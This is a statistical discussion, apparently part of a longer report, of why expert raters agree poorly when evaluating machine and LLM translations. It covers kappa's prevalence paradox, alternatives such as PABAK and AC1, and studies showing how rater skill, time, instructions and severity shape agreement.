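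### Sampling across quality levels

Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which items to have rated. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested language models by having them translate English sentences into another language and back. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the results from 1 to 5 for how much of the original meaning survived. The linguists compared two English texts, so they didn't need to know the other language.

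Most such results score near the top of the scale. To test agreement over the full range, Burkert and colleagues took equal numbers from four quality bands, which they defined by the average score of three LLM judges. Across all 300 items, the linguists' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69. Within each band it was much lower:

| LLM judges' average score | Same score from two linguists | Scores within one point | Alpha |
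|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to below 2 | 67% | 83% | 0.48 |
| 2 to below 3 | 35% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 3 to below 4 | 36% | 76% | 0.47 |
| 4 to 5 | 65% | 91% | 0.31 |
| All items | 51% | 79% | 0.69 |

Alpha is lowest in the top band, although the linguists' scores there were within one point of each other more often than in any other band. Nearly all the translations in that band were good, so the scores would often have been close by chance, which alpha corrects for.

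Sampling items evenly across the score bands can make reliability much higher, even when the raters are equally precise. For example, if the true scores are at the middle of each band (1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5) and the noise variance is 0.5, equal numbers of items in each band give a real variance of 1.25 and a reliability of 0.71. With 90% of the items in the top band and 10% in the one below, the real variance is 0.09 and reliability is 0.15.

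Burkert and colleagues call their balanced sample a more stringent test of agreement than everyday scoring. That's true of raw agreement, because the middle bands are the hardest to score consistently. The opposite is true of alpha, which would probably have been lower than 0.69 in a sample with the usual proportion of near-perfect results.

The balanced sample suits their test of whether LLM judges could follow human scores from bad to good, but it doesn't show that the linguists could reliably rank two of the best models. The same caution applies to the deliberately damaged sentences in Aranberri's set and the professional reference translations that raised kappa in the 2010 WMT campaign.

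### Agreement among the best systems

Agreement also falls when professional translators compare the strongest systems. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, selected five pairs of systems in each of two language directions, using an automatic metric to find pairs of similar quality. Three translators worked on each document in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of the two. Song and colleagues then converted every result into a preference or a tie and calculated alpha:

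| | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all five pairs | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Chinese–English, top two systems | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| English–German, all five pairs | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| English–German, top two systems | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Alpha is lower for the top two systems in all six comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the same translators rated the same texts in all three ways. Alpha never fell to zero, so experts can still agree to some extent when comparing strong systems.

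The table also shows how much noise matters when real differences are small. In the English–German top pair, alpha was 0.12 when translators marked errors in each translation separately and 0.26 when they saw both together. The translations, and so the real differences between them, were the same in both cases. Alpha was probably lower when they worked separately because they often marked an error in one translation and missed the identical error in the other, creating a false difference. In Chinese–English, translators treated shared errors the same way 27% of the time when working separately and 68% when they saw both translations side by side.

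Agreement on individual passages was low, but the translators still separated the systems overall. In the top pair of Chinese–English systems, the same system came out ahead under all three methods, and the gap was larger than chance would easily explain (p between 0.013 and 0.025).

As translations improve, the remaining errors are also harder to agree on. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, comparing the marks from separate rounds of human raters gave an F1 score of 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and 0.10 for judging that a passage had no errors at all. Error-free passages were rare in that data, which alone keeps F1 low. But the researchers also point out that raters reading several near-perfect paragraphs often disagree about whether a small flaw counts as an error. As systems improve, comparisons between them depend more on these small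 flaws. The real variance in quality shrinks and noise makes up a larger share of the total, which lowers reliability.

Chance-corrected statistics can also fall simply because almost every translation passes. This happened in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), where raters agreed on 68% to 77% of items but kappa was 0.28 or lower.

### What a low value doesn't prove

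Near-equal translations produce a low QWK, but a low QWK doesn't prove that the translations are nearly equal. Reliability is a fraction, and it can be small because the real differences are small or because everything else is large. Several other situations would give the same number:

- The translations differ, but the raters missed it. Closer reading often finds more, as in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), where standard WMT annotation covered only 21% of the errors that a more thorough process found.
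- The raters were tired or rushed, or the criteria were vague.
- The raters saw the same differences and valued them differently.
- One system was better by a similar margin in nearly every pair. This is close to the opposite of near-equality.
- A rater or the software mixed up the direction of some answers. Vanbelle and colleagues note that a negative weighted kappa can mean that one rater read the scale backwards. If this affects about half of one rater's answers, the matches and contradictions cancel out and kappa lands near zero. In the 2026 study, the order of the two translations was random and the researchers converted the answers back afterwards, so such a mistake was possible, though nothing in the results suggests that it happened.

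The radiologists could tell the two translations apart at least some of the time, even if the translations were almost equally good. If they couldn't, each would have preferred the two versions about equally often, but Radiologist 1 chose the LLM's version in 77 of 120 preferences and Radiologist 2 chose the human-edited one in 60 of 92. For either rater, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

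Both radiologists were therefore responding to a consistent difference between the versions. It may have been style, since DeepSeek's sentences were shorter. The translations could have been nearly equal in quality but still easy to tell apart, with each radiologist preferring a different style.

The two versions weren't equally good in every report, either. DeepSeek translated "sequela fibrotic changes" (scarring left by an earlier illness) with a term closer to "prognostic symptom". It also translated "tree-in-bud appearance", a CT scan pattern, literally into Japanese, though Japanese radiologists always write the term in English. Both radiologists preferred the human-edited terminology in these reports.

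QWK for terminology was 0.056. Four or five reports in which both radiologists spotted the same error would be enough to produce that value, even if their choices on all the others were unrelated. A QWK near zero therefore doesn't rule out a few serious mistranslations that both experts noticed.

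## Low kappa despite high raw agreement

When nearly all ratings fall in one category, such as "acceptable", chance agreement is so high that two experts can give the same verdict on nine translations out of ten and still have a kappa of zero.

### How one common rating lowers kappa

Suppose two experts mark the same 100 translations as acceptable or unacceptable. Each rejects five, but they never reject the same one:

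| | Expert 2 accepts | Expert 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1 accepts** | 90 | 5 |
| **Expert 1 rejects** | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 90%. Each expert accepts 95% of the translations, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and kappa is slightly negative:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

If both experts accept a share p of the translations, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). The formula then simplifies to:

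kappa = 1 − (share of items the raters disagree on) ÷ 2p(1 − p)

As p approaches 1, the divisor shrinks towards zero, so the same few disagreements cost more and more. Here is what happens to kappa when raw agreement stays at 90%:

| Share of translations each expert accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

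When experts accept almost every translation, kappa depends on whether they reject the same ones. If two experts each reject five translations out of 100, the expected number of shared rejections by chance is 5 × 5 ÷ 100 = 0.25. Kappa would be 0.16 with one shared rejection, 0.37 with two, and 1 with all five. The 90 or so translations that both experts accept have almost no effect on kappa.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect and a second paradox in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). For the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when two raters differ in how often they use a category than when they use it equally often. If one expert accepted all 100 translations and the other rejected ten, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 90% and kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.

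### Machine-translated conversation

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, native speakers read translated lines of film and television dialogue and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a Korean line used the polite level of speech. For Indonesian, Bengali and Korean, three people per language answered the same questions on roughly 190 items. About 80% of the answers were "yes".

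The study used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters that calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers. The paper gives chance agreement as 67% to 68%, although the Bengali figures imply 64%. The last three columns here follow from the published raw agreement and kappa:

| | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement | Share of "no" answers | Chance that a second rater also says "no" |
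|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.0% | 0.093 | 67% | 21% | 28% |
| Bengali | 68.6% | 0.125 | 64% | 23% | 33% |
| Korean | 77.2% | 0.280 | 68% | 20% | 42% |

The paper attributes the low kappas to the large share of "yes" answers and argues that the raters were not answering at random. This is convincing for Korean, where a second rater was twice as likely to say "no" if the first had done so. It is less convincing for Indonesian, where the raters agreed only three percentage points more often than expected by chance and kappa is about two standard errors above zero.

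The skew explains why 70% agreement gives such a low kappa, but the Indonesian raters also disagreed about which translations failed. They may have had too little information, because they never saw the original line. According to the paper, 18% to 43% of the recurring questions, depending on the language, required knowledge of the source.

### Ordered scales

The same thing happens on scales with more than two points when raters use only the top of the scale. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two tax law experts rate an LLM's summaries of legal issues from Italian court judgments. Both rated the same 28 issues from 1 to 5 on nine aspects. For the form of the summary, which covers readability and legal wording, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but QWK was −0.11.

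Only one pattern of scores fits the published averages. Both experts gave a 5 to 22 issues. One expert gave a 4 to four other issues, and the second gave a 4 to the remaining two, so no issue got a 4 from both. Weighting the disagreements doesn't change kappa, because they are all the same size and the weight cancels out of the formula.

The same experts reached a QWK of 0.74 on legal language. The published statistics imply that both gave the same issue a 3 and another a 4, and these two shared low marks out of 28 were enough to produce a high value. On a third aspect, the outcome of the case, both gave every issue a 5, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

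### Telling the two situations apart

The radiologists who compared chest CT translations also had a kappa near zero, but their raw agreement was itself at chance level. To find out which situation a low kappa reflects, a reader can make three checks:

1. Compare raw agreement with one divided by the number of categories. If they are close, as in the chest CT study, the raters really did disagree, and a different statistic won't change that.
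2. If raw agreement is much higher, look at the rating distribution. When one category holds 80% or more of the ratings, chance agreement is high and kappa depends on the few ratings outside it.
3. Calculate agreement on the rare category alone, which is twice the number of shared rejections divided by the two raters' total rejections. Then compare it with how often the raters reject anything. If the two figures are about the same, a rejection by one rater says nothing about what the other will do.

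The third check is similar to a suggestion in Cicchetti and Feinstein's 1990 companion paper to report agreement separately for positive and negative ratings.

*BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,000 answers that doctors had written to patients' questions. Two other doctors then judged whether each answer was correct and complete. They agreed on 90.4% of the answers, but kappa was −0.011. Each set of ratings contained 100 rejections, and only four answers were rejected in both, compared with the five expected by chance.

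Ahmed and colleagues call kappa uninformative here because of the skew, though they acknowledge that they can't claim agreement beyond chance. But with 2,000 answers, kappa is informative and fairly precise (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). If the doctors had been spotting the same bad answers, they would have both rejected dozens of the same ones.

The researchers kept only answers that both doctors accepted, and they call this rule conservative. But if one doctor's rejections were unrelated to the other's, the 196 answers they discarded may have been no worse than the 1,804 they kept.

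The legal study, by contrast, is too small to show much about whether its experts share a standard. One expert gave four low marks and the other gave two, and with those counts chance alone would produce no overlap 73% of the time. The kappa of −0.11 is compatible with their sharing one or not.

### Alternatives to kappa

Several statistics replace or drop kappa's estimate of chance agreement. The simplest is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), from Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's *Bias, Prevalence and Kappa* (1993). It fixes chance agreement at the value for raters who use every category equally often. With two categories, that is 50%:

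PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

With K categories, PABAK is (K × raw agreement − 1) ÷ (K − 1), so it rescales raw agreement without adding information.

Two other quantities connect it to ordinary kappa. The prevalence index, P, is the number of shared acceptances minus shared rejections, divided by the number of items. The bias index, B, is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the number of items. Then:

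kappa = (PABAK − P² + B²) ÷ (1 − P² + B²)

For the 100 translations, PABAK is 0.80, P is 0.90 and B is 0. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = −0.05, as before. Because B is 0, the whole drop from 0.80 to −0.05 comes from the prevalence index.

AC1 is a more elaborate attempt. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some items. A guess between two categories matches the other rater's choice half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from the rating distribution as 4p(1 − p), where p is the raters' average share of "acceptable" ratings. This is 1 when they split their ratings evenly and near 0 when almost everything falls in one category. Half of it is the chance agreement:

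AC1 = (raw agreement − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p))

When both experts accept 95% of translations, kappa's chance agreement is 90.5% and AC1's is 9.5%.

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, two scores one point apart count as 15/16 of a match. The chance term also changes, to:

(sum of the credits in all K × K cells) ÷ (K × (K − 1)) × (sum of π(1 − π) over the categories)

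Here π is the average share of ratings in a category. For the form of the legal summaries, weighted agreement is 0.987 and chance agreement is 0.179, so AC2 is 0.98, while QWK is −0.11.

Researchers can also skip the chance correction and report how often raters are within one point of each other, which was 100% for the form of the summaries.

The table compares these statistics for four sets of ratings. In Gwet's example, two raters decide whether 125 people have a trait. They both say yes for 118 people, disagree about seven, and never both say no.

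| | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 translations (invented) | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gwet's example | 94% | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Doctors' answers (Ahmed and colleagues) | 90% | −0.01 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Chest CT translations, overall quality | 31% | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The alternatives raise the value in the three skewed cases but not in the chest CT study.

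### Whether the alternatives hide a problem

Critics object that these statistics can make uninformative ratings look reliable. If two raters each rejected 5% of the answers at random without reading them, they would agree on 90.5% of the answers on average, with a PABAK of 0.81 and an AC1 of 0.895. The doctors' actual values were 0.808 and 0.894, so neither statistic distinguishes their ratings from random ones.

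AC2 has the same problem on a five-point scale. Two raters who chose between 4 and 5 by coin toss for every summary would get an AC2 of about 0.94 and would always be within one point of each other. In the legal study, AC2 ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the nine aspects. Piccioli and colleagues say that AC2 gives a more faithful picture than kappa, but values that high don't show that the experts could tell a better summary from a worse one.

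Gwet would reply that people who guess don't accept 95% of what they see. In his model, guesses split evenly between the categories, so a very uneven distribution is evidence that the raters mostly knew the answer. He acknowledges that random ratings may not always split evenly. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out a related limit, which is that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify entirely at random.

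The dispute therefore depends on how a careless rater behaves. A reviewer who skims fluent translations probably accepts nearly everything, and AC1 would count those acceptances as informed judgments. Gwet's assumption that careless raters choose at random, with equal odds, seems weak for this kind of work.

A better defence is that shared acceptances, like shared ties in a pairwise comparison, can be useful evidence even though kappa obscures it. This holds only if the experts would have rejected bad translations, and their shared acceptances can't show that. For Ahmed and colleagues, some evidence comes from a separate task in which two doctors scored 600 chatbot answers that ranged from useless to correct. They gave the same score only 62.5% of the time, yet QWK was 0.76. Doctors can therefore agree about medical answers when the quality varies widely, although they did not agree on which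 of their colleagues' answers to reject.

The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of university instructors graded students' research proposals and the students' reviews of each other's proposals. The instructors agreed more on the reviews than on the proposals by raw agreement with quadratic weights (0.89 versus 0.79), but less by Krippendorff's alpha (0.13 versus 0.20). Scores on many of the criteria were heavily skewed, and Zyska and colleagues consider the weighted agreement more informative in such cases.

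Verbal labels add to the confusion. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) had two bilingual speakers check whether prompts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, were fluent and meant the same as the English versions. The paper describes a PABAK of 0.97 to 1.00 as "almost-perfect" agreement, the top label on Landis and Koch's scale for kappa. For a yes-or-no verdict, a PABAK of 0.97 means the raters matched on 98.5% of items, whether or not they ever rejected the same one. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the same labels to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

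Researchers can avoid much of this by publishing the table of counts. For a yes-or-no rating by two people, four numbers are enough to calculate raw agreement, kappa, PABAK and AC1, and to see how many rejections the raters shared.

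## How skill, time and instructions change what expert raters find

The two radiologists who compared the chest CT translations said that many pairs were nearly indistinguishable. The translations may have been that close, or the radiologists may have read too quickly to find the differences. Several studies have used more skilled raters, or given raters more time or clearer instructions, to check whether translations that had looked equal still did. Careful raters usually found differences, but they often disagreed about where the errors were.

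### Professional translators and less skilled raters

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as a professional. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank three English versions of 299 sentences. The versions came from a professional translator, Microsoft's system and Google Translate.

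The professional translators clearly preferred the human version to Microsoft's. The researchers also ranked it higher, but the gap was only about a third as wide and could have been due to chance. Agreement was higher between the professionals (kappa 0.254) than among the researchers (0.13), but still low. The professionals' kappa comes from a single pair of people. It also includes comparisons with Google Translate, which both groups ranked far below the other two, and such easy comparisons raise kappa.

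The amount of text the raters saw also mattered. In a second experiment, professional translators chose whether the human translation or Microsoft's conveyed the meaning better. With isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, which isn't a significant difference. With whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. Raters who see only one sentence can't notice inconsistencies between sentences. In one article, for example, Microsoft's system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

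Freitag and colleagues separated the effect of the rater from the effect of the method in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They used ten human and machine translations of the English–German and Chinese–English test sets from WMT 2020. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the passages from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked errors with MQM.

For English–German, one of the human translations had come last of ten in the original WMT ranking. Linguists had reworded it as much as they could, so it was less literal than the others. The crowd workers, using a 0-to-6 scale, placed it fifth. Professionals using the same scale placed it third, behind only the other two human translations, so the difference comes from who did the rating. The professionals who marked errors also placed it third.

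For Chinese–English, WMT's ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from professional error marking (MQM). One human translation was last of nine in WMT's ranking but second of ten with MQM.

Professionals also agreed more when they marked errors with MQM than when they gave a single score from 0 to 6. Average agreement between two raters was 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English with MQM, against 0.30 and 0.17 with the single score. Some of this advantage may come from how agreement was calculated. Freitag and colleagues sorted the MQM scores into seven bands to compare the two methods, and a passage with one minor error falls into the same band as one with one major error.

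Even with MQM, some professionals marked more harshly than others. In Chinese–English, one of the six gave an average of 3.5 error points per passage and another gave 6.3. These differences didn't favor any system, because each rater marked all ten versions of each document they rated.

### Ten times as long on each passage

Even professional translators can read too fast. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, published in November 2025 by a team mostly from the Russian technology company Yandex, is the most detailed test of this. The team took 497 English passages from WMT's 2024 campaign, each with eight Russian translations, seven from top-rated systems and one from a human translator, for a total of 3,976 translations.

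The researchers recruited 13 professional translators through editing tests and interviews, and trained them in a new method called RATE. The translators marked every error, gave it a category and rated its seriousness from 1 (arguable) to 5 (critical). They then scored the passage for accuracy and fluency, each from 0 to 100. A second group of in-house raters rated the same translations with ESA, the campaign's own method. These raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but didn't need a translation degree or experience as translators.

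The table compares both groups with the original campaign raters. A cluster is a group of systems whose ratings don't differ significantly, so more clusters mean the ratings separate the systems more finely.

| | Campaign raters (ESA) | In-house raters (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
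| Major errors per translation | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Clusters by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters by error count | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The campaign scores put seven of the eight systems in one cluster. On the same passages, the professional translators' error counts separated all eight. Much of the systems' apparent equality therefore came from the campaign ratings.

Most of the improvement came without the new method. The in-house raters used ESA, with some added examples of English–Russian errors, and still marked five times as many errors as the campaign raters. They found almost as many major errors as the professional translators did, and the extra errors the professionals found were nearly all minor, such as awkward phrasing.

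The study can't show how much of this comes from skill and how much from time, because the groups differed in both. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't afford a clean comparison, which would need the same people to use every method.

Closer reading also showed that translations with similar overall scores had different strengths. The human translation scored highest for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine system, but came third for accuracy, at 80.8, behind two machine systems at 83.7 and 82.4. The overall ranking depends on how accuracy and fluency are combined. The human translation was narrowly first on their average and third on MQM error points.

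Only one professional translator rated each passage, so the study does not measure how well the RATE translators agreed with each other. It reports agreement only for the in-house raters, who rated the whole set two more times so that three people had marked each passage. On average, 59% of the errors one rater marked overlapped with a mark from another.

The paper calls this reasonably good, but the calculation inflates the overlap by counting a passage as 100% when a rater marked no errors in it. The same applies to the finding that the professional translators caught 90% of the errors that campaign raters had marked, because the campaign raters marked so few errors that they must have left many passages without any.

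More careful raters can still leave out errors that others mark. The professional translators marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house raters had marked. They either missed the other 35% or didn't consider them errors.

### Two experts on the same translation

Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up study, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026), in which three professional translators rated each item. They needed to know how well experts agree with each other before they could judge how well LLMs agree with experts. The study used 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations, and a pool of 35 translators. The translators trained in RATE, discussed difficult cases together before they started, and spent a median of 14 minutes on each translation.

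To measure how far two experts' marks overlap, Popov and colleagues used F1, which combines two percentages. Suppose one expert marks 10 errors and another marks 12, and 5 of them match. The second expert found 5 of the first expert's 10 errors, a recall of 50%. Of the second expert's 12 marks, 5 match the first expert's, a precision of 42%. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of marks:

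F1 = 2 × 5 ÷ (10 + 12) = 45.5%

This happens to equal the F1 between the experts in the study. Each expert marked a little over five errors per translation, and fewer than half of those matched another expert's.

The matching rule was already lenient, counting two marks as a match if they overlapped by even one character. Under a stricter rule that gives only partial credit for partial overlap, F1 falls to about 40%. When Popov and colleagues had an LLM match marks that described the same error, regardless of their boundaries, F1 rose to 53%. The experts therefore disagree mostly about which errors there are, and much less about where each one begins and ends.

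Agreement was better on serious errors. Even with 14 minutes per translation, though, trained professionals marked only 65% of the errors that a colleague rated as major. The figure was 54% if they also had to rate the error as at least moderately serious.

Popov and colleagues also checked how often experts preferred the same translation in each pair. The experts agreed in 75.3% of cases when the researchers calculated preferences from error scores, 67.3% with accuracy scores and 70.0% with fluency scores.

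An expert choosing at random between two translations would match a colleague half the time, so 50% is roughly the floor. The three figures are about 51%, 35% and 40% of the way from there to perfect agreement. These would be the kappa values if the experts favored each translation equally often. Agreement on error scores may be highest because a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and experts agree more about major errors.

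The floor is only approximate because a rater can also give both translations the same score. The campaign raters matched the experts in only 42.7% of cases, less often than a coin flip would. They marked so few errors that they probably often scored both translations the same, and a tie can't match an expert's preference.

| Raters compared with the experts | Experts' errors they found | Their marks that matched an expert's | F1 | Same preference (error scores) |
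|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 47% | 44% | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| In-house rater, two translations side by side | 39% | 47% | 42.8% | 68.0% |
| In-house rater, one translation at a time | 32% | 46% | 37.7% | 65.0% |
| Campaign rater | 12% | 62% | 20.6% | 42.7% |

The campaign raters read too quickly and found only one in eight of the errors the experts marked, but an expert had usually also marked the errors they did find. The in-house raters took a median of five minutes and came close to the experts on F1, especially when they could see both translations. An expert's rating costs about seven times as much, according to Popov and colleagues.

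The experts agreed far more than the two radiologists, who chose the same translation in 47% of the reports where both had a preference. But Popov and colleagues deliberately selected passages whose translations seemed to differ in quality, which makes agreement easier, so the radiologists might not have reached 70% even by reading for 14 minutes.

### Errors that raters miss the first time

Two experts' marks can differ because each overlooks some errors or because they disagree about what an error is. Riley and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving professional translators a finished set of MQM marks to correct. Each set came from the same translator, another translator or software, and the translators didn't know which. The texts were news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German.

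| | Chinese–English, own marks | Chinese–English, another translator's | English–German, own marks | English–German, another translator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11% | 25% | 10% | 21% |
| Changed | 8% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Kept | 81% | 62% | 83% | 67% |
| New errors added | 30% | 59% | 41% | 55% |

The translators kept more than 80% of their own marks but added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number, so they had missed many errors that they recognised on a second reading. They deleted twice as large a share of another translator's marks as of their own, which suggests that translators also differ in what they count as an error.

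These figures give a rough estimate of how much missed errors contribute to disagreement. Suppose two experts have identical standards and each independently notices a share q of the errors. They both notice a share q², so their F1 is q² ÷ q = q. If a rater finds the same share of the remaining errors on a second reading, the number of marks grows by a fraction 1 − q. Additions of 30% and 41% therefore give a q of about 0.7 and 0.6.

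Experts with identical standards would therefore reach an F1 of 60% to 70%, well above the 45.5% Popov and colleagues found. The difference suggests that missed errors don't account for all the disagreement. But errors a rater misses once are probably harder to spot the second time too, so the true q is likely to be lower and missed errors may explain more of the disagreement than this estimate implies. The two studies also used different languages and methods.

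A second reading raised agreement a little. Riley and colleagues measured the overlap between raters' marks character by character as an F1 score, with half credit when raters marked the same characters but disagreed on how serious the error was. F1 rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.37 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. Part of the rise could come from raters marking more errors, since longer lists overlap more by chance. But raters also agreed more often on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. This agreement rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to as much as 66% for English–German.

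Raters who work from existing error marks may accept them without checking. Riley and colleagues tested translators by planting false marks for major errors in one document per language pair. The translators left 13% of these marks untouched in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Most accepted few of them, but one kept 79%.

### Clearer instructions and better questions

Instructions also affect what the same raters find. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations with the standard ESA guidelines and with a revised version that had a tutorial, a scale in steps of 5 instead of single points, and a description of each range of scores. With the revised guidelines, the translators marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8 and took about 10% longer. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average instead of 15.9.

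In a larger experiment with different translators, showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the average difference between raters from 20 points to 17 and cut the time per passage by almost a third. But the translators marked only 1.5 errors per passage instead of 1.9, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that raters read more carefully.

Raters may also notice a problem and have no way to record it. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had ten professional translators rate Korean translations of 23 English documents with ESA. The translators saw the passages in isolation, in complete documents translated by one system, or in documents that the researchers had patched together from several systems' translations. In a patched document, the politeness level or the spelling of a name could change between passages.

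This barely showed in the scores. Coherent documents averaged 86.1 points and patched ones 86.9, and the translators marked about 2.3 errors per passage in both. Krippendorff's alpha for the raters was between 0.13 and 0.23 in all three formats.

In a separate check, three raters saw the same six passages in a coherent and a patched version and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They chose the coherent version in 87.3% of 102 trials, with an alpha of 0.73. The alpha is high partly because the researchers built a large difference into every pair, so it isn't directly comparable with the alphas for ESA scores. But the raters could clearly notice the inconsistency when asked about consistency.

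This seems to conflict with Läubli and colleagues, whose professional translators judged the machine translations less favourably when they saw whole articles. The difference is probably due to the form of the rating. Läubli and colleagues asked for one verdict on the whole article, while the Korean raters scored each passage separately and had no obvious place to record that two acceptable passages didn't fit together.

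### Separating systems without agreeing on passages

Expert ratings can separate translation systems without close agreement between raters. The translators in the Korean study agreed poorly on individual passages, but their average scores separated the nine machine systems and one human translation into four to six clusters, depending on the format. The RATE translators' error counts separated all eight systems.

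Systems can separate clearly even when raters barely agree. Suppose one system beats another by half an error point on average, but the difference a rater finds on a single passage typically varies by 5 points, for reasons that other raters don't share. Over 497 passages, the standard error of the average difference is 5 ÷ √497 = 0.22. The half-point lead is more than two standard errors, so the systems fall into separate clusters.

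On a single passage, though, the rater will prefer the better system only about 54% of the time. Two such raters would choose the same translation on 0.54² + 0.46², or 50.3%, of passages, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The RATE study used a rank-based test instead of this calculation, but the principle is the same.

The RATE study divided its passages among 13 translators, so one translator's preference for a particular system could affect only part of the data.

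## Where experts' standards differ

Professional translators who spent 14 minutes on each translation still matched fewer than half of each other's error marks. Some of the mismatch comes from inattention, and more time or a second reading reduces that part. The rest comes from differences in standards, which each expert may apply consistently. One expert may be more severe than another, weigh the qualities of a translation differently, or prefer one system's style. Differences in severity rarely change which system ranks higher, but differences in weighting and preference can.

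### Severity

Suppose two experts score translations by systems X and Y from 0 to 100, with these averages:

| | System X | System Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 85 | 80 | X ahead by 5 |
| Expert 2 | 70 | 65 | X ahead by 5 |

Expert 2 scores both systems 15 points lower than Expert 1 does, so the two agree that X is 5 points better than Y. But the difference in severity distorts the comparison if the experts divide the work unevenly. If Expert 1 scored only Y and Expert 2 scored only X, Y would appear to lead by 80 to 70.

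Kunilovskaya (2015), in *How Far Do We Agree on the Quality of Translation?*, had two translation teachers mark the errors in 27 student translations from English into Russian. The published overlap implies that one marked about 630 errors and the other about 450, but both found a very similar ratio of errors in meaning to errors in Russian. The teachers then discussed the results, revised the error categories and prepared a reference translation. On the next text, they marked about 450 and 430 errors.

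Differences in raters' severity can account for most of the variation in a set of ratings. In *Building from Scratch* (2025), five people rated LLM output that matched legal terms across languages. For translation quality, the reliability of their average score was 0.773 when differences in severity didn't count as error and 0.280 when they did. These figures imply that 82% of the variation came from the raters' severity, 7% from real differences between items and 11% from everything else. The ICC for a single rater was 0.072 with severity counted as error, but two raters' scores would have had a correlation of about 0.4, because correlation ignores differences in severity.

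Correlation ignores how strict each rater is because it depends only on whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis recommend correlation for judging the reliability of human ratings. They reviewed 135 papers on machine-written text and found that most of the ratings fell below the usual thresholds for agreement.

### Weighting

Two experts can agree about every quality of two translations and still disagree about which is better, because they weight those qualities differently. For example, both may give the same scores for accuracy and fluency, but one counts accuracy as 80% of the overall score and the other counts it as 40%.

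| | Accuracy | Fluency | Overall, Expert 1 | Overall, Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| System Y | 80 | 90 | 82 | 86 |

Expert 1 ranks X first and Expert 2 ranks Y first. Y overtakes X when accuracy counts for less than two-thirds of the score. Different weights can reverse a ranking only when each system is better on at least one quality. If X had led on both, it would have ranked first with any weights.

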